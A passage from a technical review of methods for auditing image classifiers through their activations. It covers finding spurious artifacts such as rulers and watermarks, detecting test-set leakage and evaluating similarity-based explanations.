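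*Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification* (2025) follows much the same steps with brain scans. It also averages the heatmaps in each group, so a person can see which regions mattered without opening every scan.

Input heatmaps are similar only if the artifact is in roughly the same place in each image. In Pahde and colleagues' skin classifier, SpRAy grouped photographs with a black circle around the lesion, but photographs with rulers were scattered across the whole map.

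*Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) adapted SpRAy to large datasets and to the relevance of units in hidden layers. It also ranked classes by how cleanly their images separate into groups, which helps when there are too many classes to inspect. Pahde and colleagues pooled the hidden-layer relevance over positions, and with this change the rulers did form a group.

An artifact can also be too common to stand out. The static noise was in half the heart recordings of one condition, and these recordings formed a coherent group but not an unusual one. Prototypical concept-based explanations (PCX), from *Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary* (2023), can help here because they also describe the network's typical behaviour. For each class, PCX fits a mixture of Gaussians to the pooled relevance vectors r:

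p(r) = π₁N(r; μ₁, Σ₁) + … + π_K N(r; μ_K, Σ_K)

Here π is a group's share of the images, μ its average relevance vector and Σ its spread. Each average is a prototype, a typical way for the network to reach that answer. Suppose one unit responds to irregular borders and another to rulers. If the melanoma class has prototypes at (8, 1) and (2, 7), rulers contributed most to the diagnosis in the second group of melanomas. An image far from every prototype has a low p(r) and counts as an outlier.

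*Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary* used this to find a grey Chinese watermark in the "carton" class of an image classifier. The watermark was the most relevant concept for the prototype, so a search for outliers alone could easily have missed it. For the heart recordings, Pahde and colleagues had inserted noise into 50% of the test data from the affected class, and one prototype covered the same share.

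PCX can also check new images after the audit. *Concept-based explanations of Segmentation and Detection models in Natural Disaster Management* (2026) uses it with networks that outline floods and detect cars, comparing each new prediction with the nearest prototype.

Pahde and colleagues found all the artifacts they considered, but not with every method. They easily found the extra brightness by grouping X-rays but not by looking for unusual neurons, and PCX gave no clear timestamp prototype for the ViT. They also knew in advance which artifacts were there, and an auditor who didn't might miss them when looking at the same groups.

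### Deciding whether a group is a fault

An unusual group may reflect valid behaviour that the network rarely uses. Pahde and colleagues therefore want medical experts to judge the groups. In the melanoma class, for example, they found a set of unusual neurons that respond to a bluish tint. The tint could come from the camera, but dermatologists also recognise a blue-white veil over a mole as a sign of melanoma.

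Ink marks and pacemakers are difficult for a different reason. A dermatologist may have marked a lesion because it looked suspicious, and a patient with a pacemaker is more likely than most to have an enlarged heart. Both are real evidence about the patient, but a hospital probably doesn't want a diagnosis that depends on them. Whether the network should use them depends on how the images came about and what the hospital wants the network to do, and the activations don't show either.

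### How well the ranking worked

The next table gives the average precision, which measures how consistently a CAV's highest-scoring images contain the artifact. It covers the best layer the researchers tried in VGG16 and ResNet50, and the only layer they tried in the ViT. Choosing the best layer by its test score slightly inflates the results for VGG16 and ResNet50.

| Artifact | Origin | VGG16 | ResNet50 | ViT |
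|---|---|---|---|---|
| Band-aid | Natural | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| Ruler | Natural | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| Pacemaker | Natural | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.47 |
| Black circle | Inserted | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.83 |
| Timestamp | Inserted | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| Extra brightness | Inserted | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Natural artifacts weren't clearly harder to find than inserted ones. This is encouraging, since people often suspect that artificial tests are too easy. But only three natural artifacts have scores, and earlier researchers had already noticed and labelled all three.

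Some of the apparent errors are probably correct results. Pahde and colleagues looked at examples from the highest-scoring 1% of images without a ruler or pacemaker label, and these contained the artifact. In the skin photographs, a high-scoring image without a "skin marker" label had barely visible ink. The purpose of the loop is to find such images, but they count as mistakes in the scores.

The inserted artifacts have the same problem to a lesser degree. Some unaltered photographs had a black circle from a real microscope, and some endoscopy images already had something like a timestamp. These images also got high scores, which may partly explain why average precision for the black circle was below 1.

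### Retraining with the new annotations

The labels are useful for more than counting rulers. Pahde and colleagues use them to retrain the networks in two main ways.

RR-ClArC penalises the network for responding to the concept direction. If f is the network's output, a its activations at one layer and h the CAV, the penalty is

(∇ₐf · h)²,

the square of how fast the output changes as the activations move along h. The other method, Right for the Right Reasons (RRR), penalises the network for responding to pixels inside a mask that covers the artifact.

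The next table gives the accuracy on test images that all contain the artifact. RRR has no result for brightness because the brightness change covers the whole image.

| Network | Training | Black circle | Timestamp | Brightness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | No penalty | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| VGG16 | RR-ClArC | 0.64 | 0.95 | **0.82** |
| VGG16 | RRR, true masks | **0.73** | **0.96** | – |
| ResNet50 | No penalty | 0.28 | 0.62 | 0.44 |
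| ResNet50 | RR-ClArC | **0.76** | **0.96** | **0.79** |
| ResNet50 | RRR, true masks | 0.51 | 0.82 | – |
| ViT | No penalty | 0.27 | 0.42 | 0.25 |
| ViT | RR-ClArC | 0.31 | 0.42 | **0.31** |
| ViT | RRR, true masks | **0.59** | **0.54** | – |

The improvement was large for VGG16 and ResNet50, and RR-ClArC reduced accuracy on images without the artifact by at most three percentage points. It barely helped the ViT, even though the ViT's measured sensitivity to the CAV fell to zero. The ViT must have been using the artifact in a way the CAV didn't capture, although the same kind of CAV had ranked images well.

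Drawing masks by hand takes a lot of work, so Pahde and colleagues also computed them from the CAV. They used layer-wise relevance propagation to divide each image's concept score among its pixels, then kept the pixels with high relevance. For VGG16, these masks worked about as well as the true ones, with accuracies of 0.73 for the circle and 0.95 for the timestamp. They worked less well for ResNet50, where the accuracies were 0.43 and 0.76.

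The computed masks for the black circle matched the true masks surprisingly poorly. Their intersection over union, the area two masks share divided by the total area they cover together, was at most 0.16. The networks responded mainly to the circle's border, while the true mask included all the black area. VGG16 still benefited from the computed masks, perhaps because they covered the part it was using.

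Subtracting the artifact's direction from the activations without retraining was riskier. It lowered the VGG16-based skin classifier's accuracy on ordinary photographs from 0.85 to 0.42. When the researchers subtracted the direction only for images that seemed to contain the artifact, accuracy was 0.84.

All these retraining results are for inserted artifacts. Pahde and colleagues don't measure whether removing a network's response to real rulers or pacemakers improves its diagnoses.

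Delzer and Bender independently tested several correction methods with little data and very strong correlations between the artifact and the label. They ran each method that needs artifact labels twice, once with the true labels and once with labels from SpRAy. Methods based on explanations generally did better than the others, but SpRAy worked poorly when the features were complex or when very few images broke the correlation. The most consistently effective method, counterfactual knowledge distillation, doesn't need artifact labels. It adds copies of the training images, altered so that the network's answer changes.

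### Images with doubtful labels

A dataset can also contain images with wrong or disputable labels. In *Concept Discovery and Dataset Exploration with Singular Value Decomposition*, Graziani, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) look for these images using directions they find without labelled examples.

They take 1% of ImageNet's training photographs and pool the activations in a late layer of Inception V3. Singular value decomposition, a close relative of principal component analysis, then gives a set of directions at right angles to each other. A direction may account for a lot of variation without affecting the answer, so they rank the directions by the average of

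(u · a(x)) × (u · ∇ₐf),

where u is the direction. The first factor is how strongly image x expresses it, and the second is how much the network's output f responds to it. Images whose projections onto the chosen directions are unusually high or low are candidates for inspection.

Some of the photographs they show are odd. One contains both a shovel and a lawn mower, so either label would be right. Another looks like a cliff but is a close-up of two ants on wood. There are also drawings and very blurred pictures.

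However, the method doesn't seem to save much work in finding images that the network gets wrong. The network misclassified 10% of the flagged training images, compared with 7% of the rest and 8% of images flagged using a random neuron or direction.

The method flagged about 220 of 1,000 validation images. Accuracy was 73% on those and 78% on the rest, but with so few flagged images, the difference could easily be chance. Some of the counts for the training images also don't fit together. The flagged 23% of the sample is roughly 2,900 images, and 184 errors among them would mean an accuracy of 94% instead of 90%.

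An image that the network gets wrong may still have the right label. A search for label errors could start with the images where the network's answer differs from the label, which doesn't require concept directions. The directions might still help explain why such an image is confusing.

### Copies and leaked test images

Near-duplicate search looks for copies of the same photograph, so two different pictures of the same dog don't count as a match. These copies matter because a network can get a test image right by remembering a copy from its training data. In *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets*, Ramos, Ramos and Garcia (2025) searched for such copies by using each test image as a query and comparing CLIP embeddings by cosine similarity. They counted images with a similarity of at least 0.98 as identical and those between 0.95 and 0.98 as near-identical.

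The search found leaked images in all 20 dataset splits analysed, which came from seven popular collections including ImageNet and COCO. Identical copies usually made up less than 3% of the test images and near-identical ones up to 7%, with the highest total at 10%. Leaks generally raised test scores but sometimes lowered them because the copy in the training data had a different label.

To choose the thresholds, Ramos and colleagues altered 5,000 photographs from Flickr30k and searched for the originals among all 31,783. The alterations included cropping, rotation, blurring and colour changes. At a threshold of 0.95, the search found every unaltered copy but only 16% of the altered ones, so the true leakage could be considerably higher than they reported.

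False matches are a less obvious problem. The false-positive rate was at most 2.08 × 10⁻⁷, or 33 of the 159 million pairs of a query and a wrong photograph. That is very few for Flickr30k, but LAION, the largest collection searched, has 407 million images. At the same rate, an average test image would have about 85 false matches there.

The rate must be much lower for most test images, since the researchers flagged at most a tenth of them. But the test on Flickr30k can't show that the matches in LAION are real copies, so a person still needs to check a sample of the matches.

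Other estimates vary widely. Ramos and colleagues cite an overlap of up to 21.5%, which CLIP's developers found with their own detector. OpenCLIP's developers found between 1% and 5% for LAION with pHash, a short code computed from an image's pixels. These figures come from different datasets and methods, so they don't show which method is most accurate.

Duplicates can raise test scores by a large amount. *Measuring Duplication, Leakage, and Rendering Dependence in Malware-as-Image Benchmarks* (2026) studies a narrow field in which researchers classify malicious programs by turning them into images. Removing duplicates lowered accuracy by 5.3 to 10.5 percentage points in the four datasets with substantial leakage and caused no measurable loss in the two with little or none.

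On the published split of the MalNet-Tiny dataset, accuracy was 22 points higher for test images with a near-duplicate in the training data than for the rest. Memorization may not explain all of that gap, because programs with many close variants may be easier to classify anyway.

### Describing the images in words

A person has to look at a group of images and guess what they share. Some newer methods produce a description instead. S²COPE, which Xiang, Zhang and Mao (2026), in *S²COPE*, introduced, starts with Qwen3-VL, a model that takes in images and writes text. It writes 16 descriptions of each image, and a separate CLIP encoder scores how well each one picks out that image from the others. For a description c of image x, the score is

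R(c, x) = log [exp(t · v / τ) / Σ exp(t · v′ / τ)],

where t is the embedding of the description, v that of the image, and τ a constant. The sum covers every image v′ in a batch of 1,300. "A small object" would fit many of these images and get a low score. Further training makes the model more likely to write high-scoring descriptions, and the whole process repeats ten times. It needs no labels.

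Xiang and colleagues trained S²COPE on photographs of plants and animals, then applied it to 29,967 skin photographs without further training. Many benign lesions in this dataset have a coloured calibration patch beside them, and malignant ones don't, so a classifier can learn that a patch means benign. The descriptions included "orange circular marker" and "green circular patch", although nobody had given the model any information about patches.

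To remove these photographs, the researchers grouped similar phrases and chose the ten groups that best matched the patches. They flagged every image that strongly matched at least one of these groups. Of the flagged images, 95.5% came from the collection with patches, and the search found 83.4% of that collection.

The method did use labels at this stage, because the researchers chose the ten groups by how well they separated that collection's photographs from the others. Someone without labels could read the phrases and choose the suspicious ones, but might not choose as well.

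Removing the 6,463 flagged images and retraining a simple classifier made it less dependent on the patches. Xiang and colleagues tested this by adding a patch to malignant images that the classifier had got right. With the patch, the classifier got 74.9% of them wrong before the removal and still got 59.9% wrong afterwards.

One reason may be that the search missed some patches. The precision and recall imply that about 7,400 training photographs had patches and that roughly 1,200 of these, all benign, remained in the data. The classifier could still learn the shortcut from them.

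Removing more than 6,000 benign photographs also makes malignant ones a larger share of the training data. This could also have contributed to the improvement, by making the classifier more likely to label a photograph malignant with or without a patch. The comparison has no control in which the researchers removed the same number of benign photographs without patches, so it is unclear how much of the 15-point drop came from finding the right images.

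Text descriptions make it easier to notice a problem that nobody was looking for. "Green circular patch" is hard to overlook in a list of skin features, while a CAV can find patches only after someone has thought of them or spotted them in a group of images. But the description has to mention the artifact, which seems less likely for a slight change in brightness. As with any search that uses a separate encoder, the results describe the dataset, not the classifier being audited.

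### Searching text in the same way

The same idea works for text, where sparse autoencoders (SAEs) provide features that often have readable labels. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) finds that SAE features are better than ordinary embeddings at retrieving texts by a property such as tone, and that they reveal larger differences between datasets than a language model does, at a half to an eighth of the cost. In an earlier post about the work, Nick and Lily describe tests on six collections of 10,000 texts each, in which SAE features matched or beat the other methods overall. The advantage was largest for properties that the wording doesn't reveal, such as a text getting stuck in a repetitive loop. Combining the SAE ranking with one from ordinary embeddings generally improved the results. But neither kind of embedding sorted tweets correctly by sentiment or emotion.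 The feature labels were also unreliable. 537 different features had the label "Offensive request from the user", and features with labels like this often responded to harmless text.

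## What can the search show about a model?

A search can show which images the network treats as alike. Someone searching a dataset for rulers would count matches that look wrong as errors, but for someone studying the network they are the most interesting results. If a search from a photograph of a fish returns people on a riverbank, the network may be recognising the fish partly by the people.

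That is only a clue, since the activations could match for some other reason. Checking it requires an experiment, such as removing the people from the images and seeing whether the network's answer changes.

### Grouping every image in a sample

A search needs a query, and people mostly choose queries for things they already suspect. Bäuerle and colleagues instead group a whole sample of images by their activations in one layer, which requires no query. They pool and scale the activations, then cluster them with the HDBSCAN algorithm. They call each group a neural activation pattern.

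HDBSCAN looks for places where the vectors are crowded together, so the user doesn't have to choose the number of groups. It first computes each image's core distance c, which is the distance to one of its nearest neighbours (the fifth, in their settings). It then replaces the distance d between two images x and y with

max(d(x, y), c(x), c(y)).

An image without close neighbours ends up far from all the others. HDBSCAN links all the images, then gradually lowers the maximum length of a link. As links break, large groups split into smaller ones, and HDBSCAN treats any group with fewer than five images as noise.

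Suppose 40 bird photographs have similar vectors, and within that set the vectors of 15 blue birds are even closer to one another, as are those of 12 white birds. HDBSCAN's default setting might return all 40 as one group. Bäuerle and colleagues keep only the smallest groups, so they would get one group of blue birds and one of white birds, and the other 13 photographs would belong to no group.

Grouping about 12,000 ImageNet photographs by their activations took around an hour per layer for a large network. In Inception V3, photographs of indigo buntings, a small blue bird, first appeared in a group with plain backgrounds, then in a group of blue birds, and at the output in a group of indigo buntings. ResNet50 V2, a variant of ResNet50, had the group with plain backgrounds but not the group of blue birds, and ResNet50 had neither.

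At the output, Inception V3 classified every bird in its group correctly, while ResNet50's group included other species that it had mislabelled. Bäuerle and colleagues suggest that the missing earlier groups and the mistakes may be connected. But one species in three networks is very little evidence, and a group may be missing only because the vectors weren't dense enough for HDBSCAN to detect it.

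Pooling by the mean, with or without the standard deviation, gave the most groups. Not pooling gave the fewest, because position then matters too. Most of the groups that appeared without pooling also appeared with it. Pooling by the maximum tended to give larger groups.

The number of groups depends partly on the images searched, so it is not a count of the concepts in a layer. More images generally gave more groups, and one group of night scenes appeared with a dataset's training images but not with its test images. ResNet50 V2 gave more groups than ResNet50, which could mean that it had learned more or just that its design is different.

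### What the top images for each neuron leave out

Looking at one neuron at a time would miss some of these groups. Suppose one neuron responds to animals and another to stripes. Zebras get an activation of 5 on both, cows get 9 and 0, and striped shirts get 0 and 9. The top images are then cows for the first neuron and shirts for the second, and zebras appear in neither list. But the zebras' vectors are nearly identical, so clustering would find them. A neuron in the next layer could also use this combination by adding the two activations and subtracting 9, which leaves 1 for a zebra and 0 for a cow or a shirt.

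The most suspicious group came from a late layer of ResNet50 V2 and showed people holding fish. Some of the output-layer groups for types of fish also contained only people holding fish. Bäuerle and colleagues then looked at ImageNet's training photographs of tench, a freshwater fish, and found that almost all show someone holding the fish. They conclude that the network may have learned the context instead of the fish.

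This confirms something about the dataset, but it leaves the question about the network open. If nearly every photograph of a tench includes a person, then any group of tench photographs will be full of people, even if the people have no effect on the network's activations. Photographs of tench without people could help to show whether the people have an effect.

The groups also have no names, so a person has to supply them. When Bäuerle and colleagues showed some unlabeled groups to eight machine-learning practitioners, most of the names the practitioners gave matched. The researchers warn that people can agree on a concept that isn't the one the network responds to, and they recommend combining the groups with other methods, such as a test with a concept activation vector.

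### Searching with part of an image

If the query is a whole photograph of a fish and a person, the user can't tell which of the two produced a match. *Interactive Visual Feature Search* (Ulrich and Fong, 2022) introduced a tool that lets the user mark just the fish. The tool shrinks the marked region to the size of the layer's activation grid and keeps the values inside it as the query. It then slides a window of the same shape over every other image's grid, computes the cosine similarity at each position, and shows the best matches.

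For a typical photograph, the last convolutional layer of ResNet50 produces 2,048 channels, each a 7 by 7 grid. A region two cells high and three cells wide gives a query of 12,288 numbers, and a window of that size fits into another photograph's grid in 30 places. Searching 50,000 photographs takes 1.5 million comparisons, so the tool computes and stores all the grids in advance.

The query keeps each position in the region separate, so a good match must have similar features in a similar arrangement. Pooling would discard this arrangement. However, a search that relies on it could miss a fish that faces the other way.

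Ulrich and Fong first used the tool to see how networks handle unfamiliar images. They searched the activations of a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet. Searching for a mosque in an ordinary test photograph returned good matches. Searching for one in a drawing and one in an unusual photograph returned poor matches with much lower similarities, which they attributed to differences in texture and scale.

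A network trained on photographs from wildlife cameras did better. Animals matched animals from other cameras with similarities around 0.9, whereas a background patch had similarities above 0.7 only with images from the same camera. This fits earlier measurements showing that the network works fairly well at new locations.

They also examined a chest X-ray classifier, using an X-ray of a patient with an enlarged heart. When they marked the heart, the closest matches were the hearts of other patients with the condition. Across the dataset, X-rays with an enlarged heart also tended to have higher similarities than those without. When they marked part of the lung, the matches had mixed diagnoses, and the distribution of similarities was practically the same for X-rays with and without an enlarged heart.

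The lung control shows that the match with the diagnosis is specific to the region around the heart. But the classifier could still be responding to something other than the heart's size, such as the leads of a pacemaker. A value in a late layer also depends on pixels well outside its own cell, so marking the heart doesn't completely exclude the rest of the chest.

Ulrich and Fong also tested the search on a case where they knew in advance what it should find. Other researchers had noticed that a VGG16 classifier often mistook vehicles on snow for snowmobiles or snowploughs, and had edited its weights to make it treat snow like asphalt. A search from a snowy road returned snow and ice in the original network, but asphalt and several cars in the edited one. This is good evidence that the tool can reveal a real change in a network, although Ulrich and Fong show only a few queries.

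Finally, they compared two ResNet50 networks trained without labels, one on ImageNet and one on PASS, a dataset with no people in it. The PASS network still matched faces to other faces, so leaving people out of the training data doesn't prevent a network from representing them. Similarity scores were generally higher for the ImageNet network, but scores from different networks aren't comparable, so this doesn't show that it represents faces better.

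Ulrich and Fong call their tool qualitative and recommend using it alongside quantitative analysis. The heart and lung comparison comes closest to quantitative analysis because it uses the similarities for the whole dataset instead of a few matches.

### A baseball turns a whale into a shark

In *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019), Carter, Armstrong and colleagues built an activation atlas, a map of the activations in one layer, and tested what they found by altering images. They ran a million ImageNet photographs through GoogLeNet and took the layer's activation vector at one random position in each. They placed these vectors on a flat map with UMAP, an algorithm that tries to keep similar vectors close together. Then they drew a grid over the map and averaged the vectors in each cell.

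An average of several hundred activations means nothing to a person, so they also turned each average v into a picture. An optimiser repeatedly adjusts an image's pixels to increase

(h · v) × cos(h, v)ⁿ,

where h is the activation vector that the image produces and n sets how much the cosine counts. The dot product rewards strong activations, and the cosine rewards having them in the right proportions. The result is a small synthetic picture, full of fur and eyes, for instance, or of water.

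The atlas also gives the labels that each cell supports. If z is the network's output for a label before the conversion to probabilities, then

h · ∇ₕz

estimates how much h adds to that output. The atlas shows the average over the cell. In a middle layer, the output for "fireboat" got support from cells that looked like windows, cranes and water, and the windows supported "streetcar" even more strongly.

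Bäuerle and colleagues object to flat maps of activations because the maps lose a lot of information and leave the viewer to find the groups. Carter and colleagues tried clustering the full vectors, but they found the resulting pictures harder to interpret. This was a subjective judgement, and they consider the question open.

The baseball appeared in a comparison of two similar labels, grey whale and great white shark, in which the cells were sorted by the label they supported more. One of the cells on the shark's side looked like a baseball's red stitching, and also like a shark's white teeth and pink mouth. In the network's last layer before the labels, this feature supported "baseball" more than any other label.

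If the network used one feature for both baseballs and sharks, adding a baseball to a photograph of a whale should make the network more likely to label it a shark. Carter and colleagues pasted a small baseball into a photograph of a grey whale, and the top label changed to "great white shark". When they made the baseball larger, the top label became "baseball".

The rest of the photograph stayed the same, so the patch must have caused the change. But it might have done so just by covering part of the whale, since shark may well already be the network's second-ranked label for a whale. The researchers therefore compared their patches with patches of random noise, which cover the same area without looking like anything.

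Other comparisons gave similar clues. A shiny metal shape that supported "steam locomotive" also separated scuba divers from snorkellers, apparently because it resembles an air tank. Noodles separated woks from frying pans less strongly, and a patch of noodles was also less effective at changing the answer. The strength of the clue roughly matched the size of the effect, which is slight further evidence for the method.

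A larger test used ten patches on 1,000 training photographs of the original class. The patches changed the network's prediction to the intended label in about two out of five photographs. Choosing the best corner and size for each photograph raised this to about half, but it also gave every patch several attempts.

A success rate of 40% is high for a patch that a person designed by looking at a map. But Carter and colleagues chose comparisons that had produced striking clues, and they say many cells and label pairs don't give an effective patch. The 40% therefore doesn't measure how often a strange-looking cell reveals a real fault. The researchers also tested only one network.

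The map can show only features that occur in the sampled images, and a badly chosen cell size can hide a feature by averaging it with others. Readers can't compare positions between layers or networks, because UMAP arranges each map differently.

### Searching for neurons instead of images

Someone has to look through an atlas to notice a baseball in it. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (Dreyer, Berend and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to search a network's neurons by typing a word instead. The method needs a foundation model such as CLIP, which is a large general-purpose network trained on very varied data.

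1. For each neuron, find the images that activate it most, typically 30 of them.
2. Crop each image to the part that contributed to the neuron's activation.
3. Embed the cropped images with the foundation model and average the embeddings. The average, v, represents the neuron.
4. Embed the search text as t, and an empty text as t₀.
5. Rank the neurons by cos(t, v) − cos(t₀, v).

Subtracting a neuron's similarity to the empty text removes similarity that has nothing to do with the concept. For example, a hypothetical neuron with a similarity of 0.27 to "watermark" and 0.26 to the empty text would score 0.01. Another with similarities of 0.25 and 0.18 would score 0.07 and rank higher.

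Dreyer and colleagues searched a ResNet50 that had more training than the standard version. Searching for "person" found neurons for hijabs and for dark skin, and searching for "watermark" found neurons for text over a picture. The same kind of comparison also works between networks. The standard ResNet50 used a mop-like feature for both mops and the Komondor, a dog whose coat looks like a mop. The network with more training had a separate feature for the dog, which may make mistakes like the one with the baseball less likely.

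### Auditing the neurons

To audit a model, the user writes a list of valid concepts for a label and a list of spurious ones. For "ox", the valid concepts included curved horns and a wide muzzle, and the spurious ones included palm trees and watermarks. Each neuron's score for a list is its highest score against any concept on that list. The user can ignore neurons with little relevance to the label.

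Several neurons that mattered for "ox" matched palm trees, carts and Indian people, probably because many of the training photographs show farmers ploughing with oxen. Some neurons matched nothing on either list, and the researchers inspected those by hand.

They then tested whether these features could make the network identify an ox in pictures without one. They generated pictures that contained the spurious features but no ox, and compared the network's "ox" output for them with its output for real photographs of oxen. They measured the difference by AUROC, which is lower when generated pictures outscore real oxen more often. The AUROC was above 0.98 for pictures with only one of the three features and 0.91 for pictures with all three. "Ox" was among the network's top five labels for more than half of the pictures with all three.

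One feature alone hardly misled the network, but a combination often did. An auditor who tested each suspicious concept separately might have concluded that none was a problem.

Dreyer and colleagues also audited 26 other ImageNet labels and found that, for every label, at least some of the relevant neurons didn't match the valid concepts. Snow contributed to "shovel", children to "screwdriver", and Black people to "steel drum". The standard is strict, because a label fails if even one relevant neuron matches no valid concept. Some mismatches are also more worrying than others. Snow is a reasonable hint that an object is a shovel, but a person's skin colour is a worrying reason to see a steel drum.

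A VGG16 classifier for melanoma had neurons for rulers, band-aids and red skin, much like the artifacts that searches of medical datasets find. One remedy was to remove 40 of the 512 neurons in one of the last layers. Another was to retrain the network on photographs with artifacts pasted in at random. Both helped slightly on ordinary photographs, with accuracy on melanomas rising from 71.4% to 72.8%.

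However, removing the neurons barely reduced the network's sensitivity to the artifacts. Adding a red tint still lowered its accuracy on other lesions by more than 20%. Only retraining had a large effect. The remaining neurons must have carried much of the information about redness, even though the search hadn't found them. The search can therefore find a neuron that responds to an artifact without finding everything the network uses to detect it.

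### When the foundation model is wrong

SemanticLens uses the audited network to select the images that represent a neuron, and a separate foundation model to interpret them. An error in the foundation model doesn't change which images are selected, but it can give the neuron the wrong name, and both the search and the audit rely on that name.

If the foundation model doesn't recognise rulers, a search for "ruler" may find nothing, and a faulty skin classifier could pass the audit. If it confuses a valid feature with an artifact, someone may remove a useful neuron. Dreyer and colleagues found no neurons for Angus or Hereford cattle and suggest that the network needs more training data for them. The search could also have failed because the foundation model can't tell these breeds from other cattle. For the melanoma classifier, the researchers switched to a foundation model trained on skin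 lesions, which should reduce such errors.

They measured the quality of the names with generated pictures. If a neuron's name is "striped texture", pictures of striped textures should activate it strongly. The score is

(a − a_min) / (a_max − a_min),

where a is the neuron's average activation for pictures of its own name, and a_min and a_max are its lowest and highest averages for any name on the list. A perfect name scores 1. The next table gives the average scores for three foundation models across five classifiers and three lists of names, with mean pooling. It also shows the effect of embedding each name as part of a phrase such as "photograph of a mug" instead of alone.

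| Foundation model | Name alone | Name in a phrase |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, trained by OpenAI | 0.454 | 0.518 |
| CLIP, trained on LAION | 0.435 | 0.491 |
| Mobile-CLIP | **0.497** | **0.542** |

The classifiers and their neurons are the same throughout, so the differences come only from how the names and images are embedded. Changing the wording affected the scores about as much as changing the foundation model. The standard errors are around 0.03, so some of the gaps are uncertain, but even the best score is far from 1. The foundation model doesn't account for all of the shortfall, because the list may not contain a good name for every neuron.

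The test may also be too lenient. Stable Diffusion, which generated the pictures, uses a CLIP model to encode its prompts, so an error in how CLIP represents a concept could produce both a wrong name and misleading pictures for checking that name.

Averaging causes a different kind of error. If half of a neuron's images show fur and half show farmers, the average embedding lies between the two and may match neither word well. Dreyer and colleagues describe neuron 179 in one layer as responding to long fur. Elsewhere they describe it as an unnamed neuron that turned out to respond to Indian people. One of the numbers may be a misprint, but the neuron could also respond to both long fur and Indian people, since they often appear together in photographs of oxen. Looking at the neuron's top images would probably show which explanation is right.

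## Do the retrieved images show what the model relied on?

Suppose a classifier labels a photograph "cat", and a search of its training data returns five cats with similar activations. The search only compared activations, so we would need more evidence to conclude that the network chose the label because the photograph resembles those cats. That explanation is easy to follow, since people often justify their own judgements by pointing to past cases.

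### Three claims in one sentence

The sentence about the cats combines three claims, and each needs a different test.

| Claim | Test |
|---|---|
| The network represents the images alike. | Compare their activations. |
| The feature they share affected the answer. | Change that feature in the photograph and run the network again. |
| Those training images caused the answer. | Remove them, retrain the network and run it again. |

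Suppose a skin classifier labels a photograph with a ruler as melanoma, and the 20 nearest training photographs all show melanomas with rulers. The activations may match because of the rulers even if the later layers don't use that information. Replacing the ruler with skin then wouldn't change the answer. Even if the ruler did affect the answer, retraining without the 20 photographs might not change it, because the network could learn to associate rulers with melanoma from 500 others. Training images that don't resemble the query can also affect the answer. Photographs of benign moles, for example, help determine the network's boundary between benign and malignant.

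Searching with a network's own activations can show which images the network represents similarly, but not what it relied on to make a prediction. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes a language model that can list training documents similar to its output, and states that this list "does not seek causation". If the similarities are computed from activations that feed into the model's prediction, they reflect the model's own representation by construction. Even then, the ranking depends on the scale of each unit, which is partly arbitrary.

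### Changing the feature

Ranking by relevance estimates how much a unit contributed to an answer. A more direct test is to change the image and see whether the answer changes, as in the experiment where pasting a baseball onto a picture of a whale made the model label it a shark.

One way to test whether the network relied on a feature is to delete it, for instance by painting a black rectangle over the ruler. But as *Discriminative Attribution from Counterfactuals* (2021) points out, if the network then does worse, this could mean either that the feature mattered or that the altered image is unlike anything in the training data. The paper instead generates a matching image of another class and copies the corresponding feature from it into the original.

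The ruler could plausibly be replaced with more skin. Suppose the model's probability of melanoma falls from 0.9 to 0.4 when skin replaces the ruler, but stays at 0.9 when new skin replaces an equally large area elsewhere. Then the ruler probably affected the model's answer for this photograph. If neither change has an effect, the ruler could still matter in combination with something else, as the palm trees, carts and people did for "ox".

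### Three minimal tests

Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation of Similarity-Based Explanations*, compared 14 ways to choose a similar training example as an explanation. They devised or adapted three tests that they think any such explanation should pass. They didn't edit features or retrain networks without the chosen examples, which would have taken more work.

The model randomisation test ranks the training examples by similarity to a query, first with the trained network and then with one that has random weights. It compares the two rankings by their Spearman correlation, which is 1 if the order is the same and about 0 if the two are unrelated. If training makes no difference to the ranking, the ranking can't explain what the network learned. Ranking images by their raw pixels always fails this test, because it doesn't use the network.

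The identical class test requires the most similar training example to have the label the network predicted for the query, so an explanation such as "this is a cat because it resembles this dog" would fail.

The identical subclass test randomly merges a dataset's classes into two, A and B, and trains a network to tell them apart. In CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, A might contain cats, ships, frogs, trucks and birds. If the query is a cat that the network correctly labels A, the test requires the most similar training example to be another cat, not a ship, even though ships are also labeled A.

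Hanawa and colleagues used two image datasets (MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10), two text datasets (TREC and AGNews) and two tables of measurements (Vehicle and Segment). They trained a small neural network and a logistic regression, a linear classifier without hidden layers, on each dataset. They also trained MobileNetV2, a larger image classifier, on CIFAR-10, for a total of 13 models. They repeated every test ten times with 500 queries.

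### Comparing gradients

Some of the 14 methods compare activations, and others compare gradients. The loss for a training example is −log p, where p is the probability that the network gives to the example's label. The gradient of this loss, g, lists how fast the loss changes with each weight.

If z is the query and z′ a training example, a small training step on z′ changes the weights by −η g(z′), where η is the size of the step. This changes the loss for z by approximately

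−η g(z) · g(z′).

A large positive dot product therefore means training on z′ would lower the loss for z. The query may have no label, so its gradient uses the network's predicted label.

An influence function estimates what would happen to the loss for z if someone removed z′ from the training data and retrained the network. Up to a constant factor, the estimate is

g(z) · H⁻¹g(z′),

where H, the Hessian, describes how the training loss curves as the weights change. Retraining a network once for every training example is rarely feasible, as *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) notes, so this estimate is a common substitute.

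The next table gives the results for nine of the 14 methods. The scores are the average share of queries that passed.

| What the method compares | Measure | Randomisation test | Identical class | Identical subclass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw inputs | Euclidean distance | Failed | 0.615 | 0.644 |
| Last hidden layer | Euclidean distance | Passed | 0.880 | 0.631 |
| Last hidden layer | Cosine similarity | Passed | 0.888 | 0.636 |
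| Last hidden layer | Dot product | Failed | 0.579 | 0.284 |
| All hidden layers | Cosine similarity | Failed | 0.871 | 0.738 |
| Loss gradients | Cosine similarity | Passed | **0.996** | **0.753** |
| Loss gradients | Dot product | Passed | 0.701 | 0.403 |
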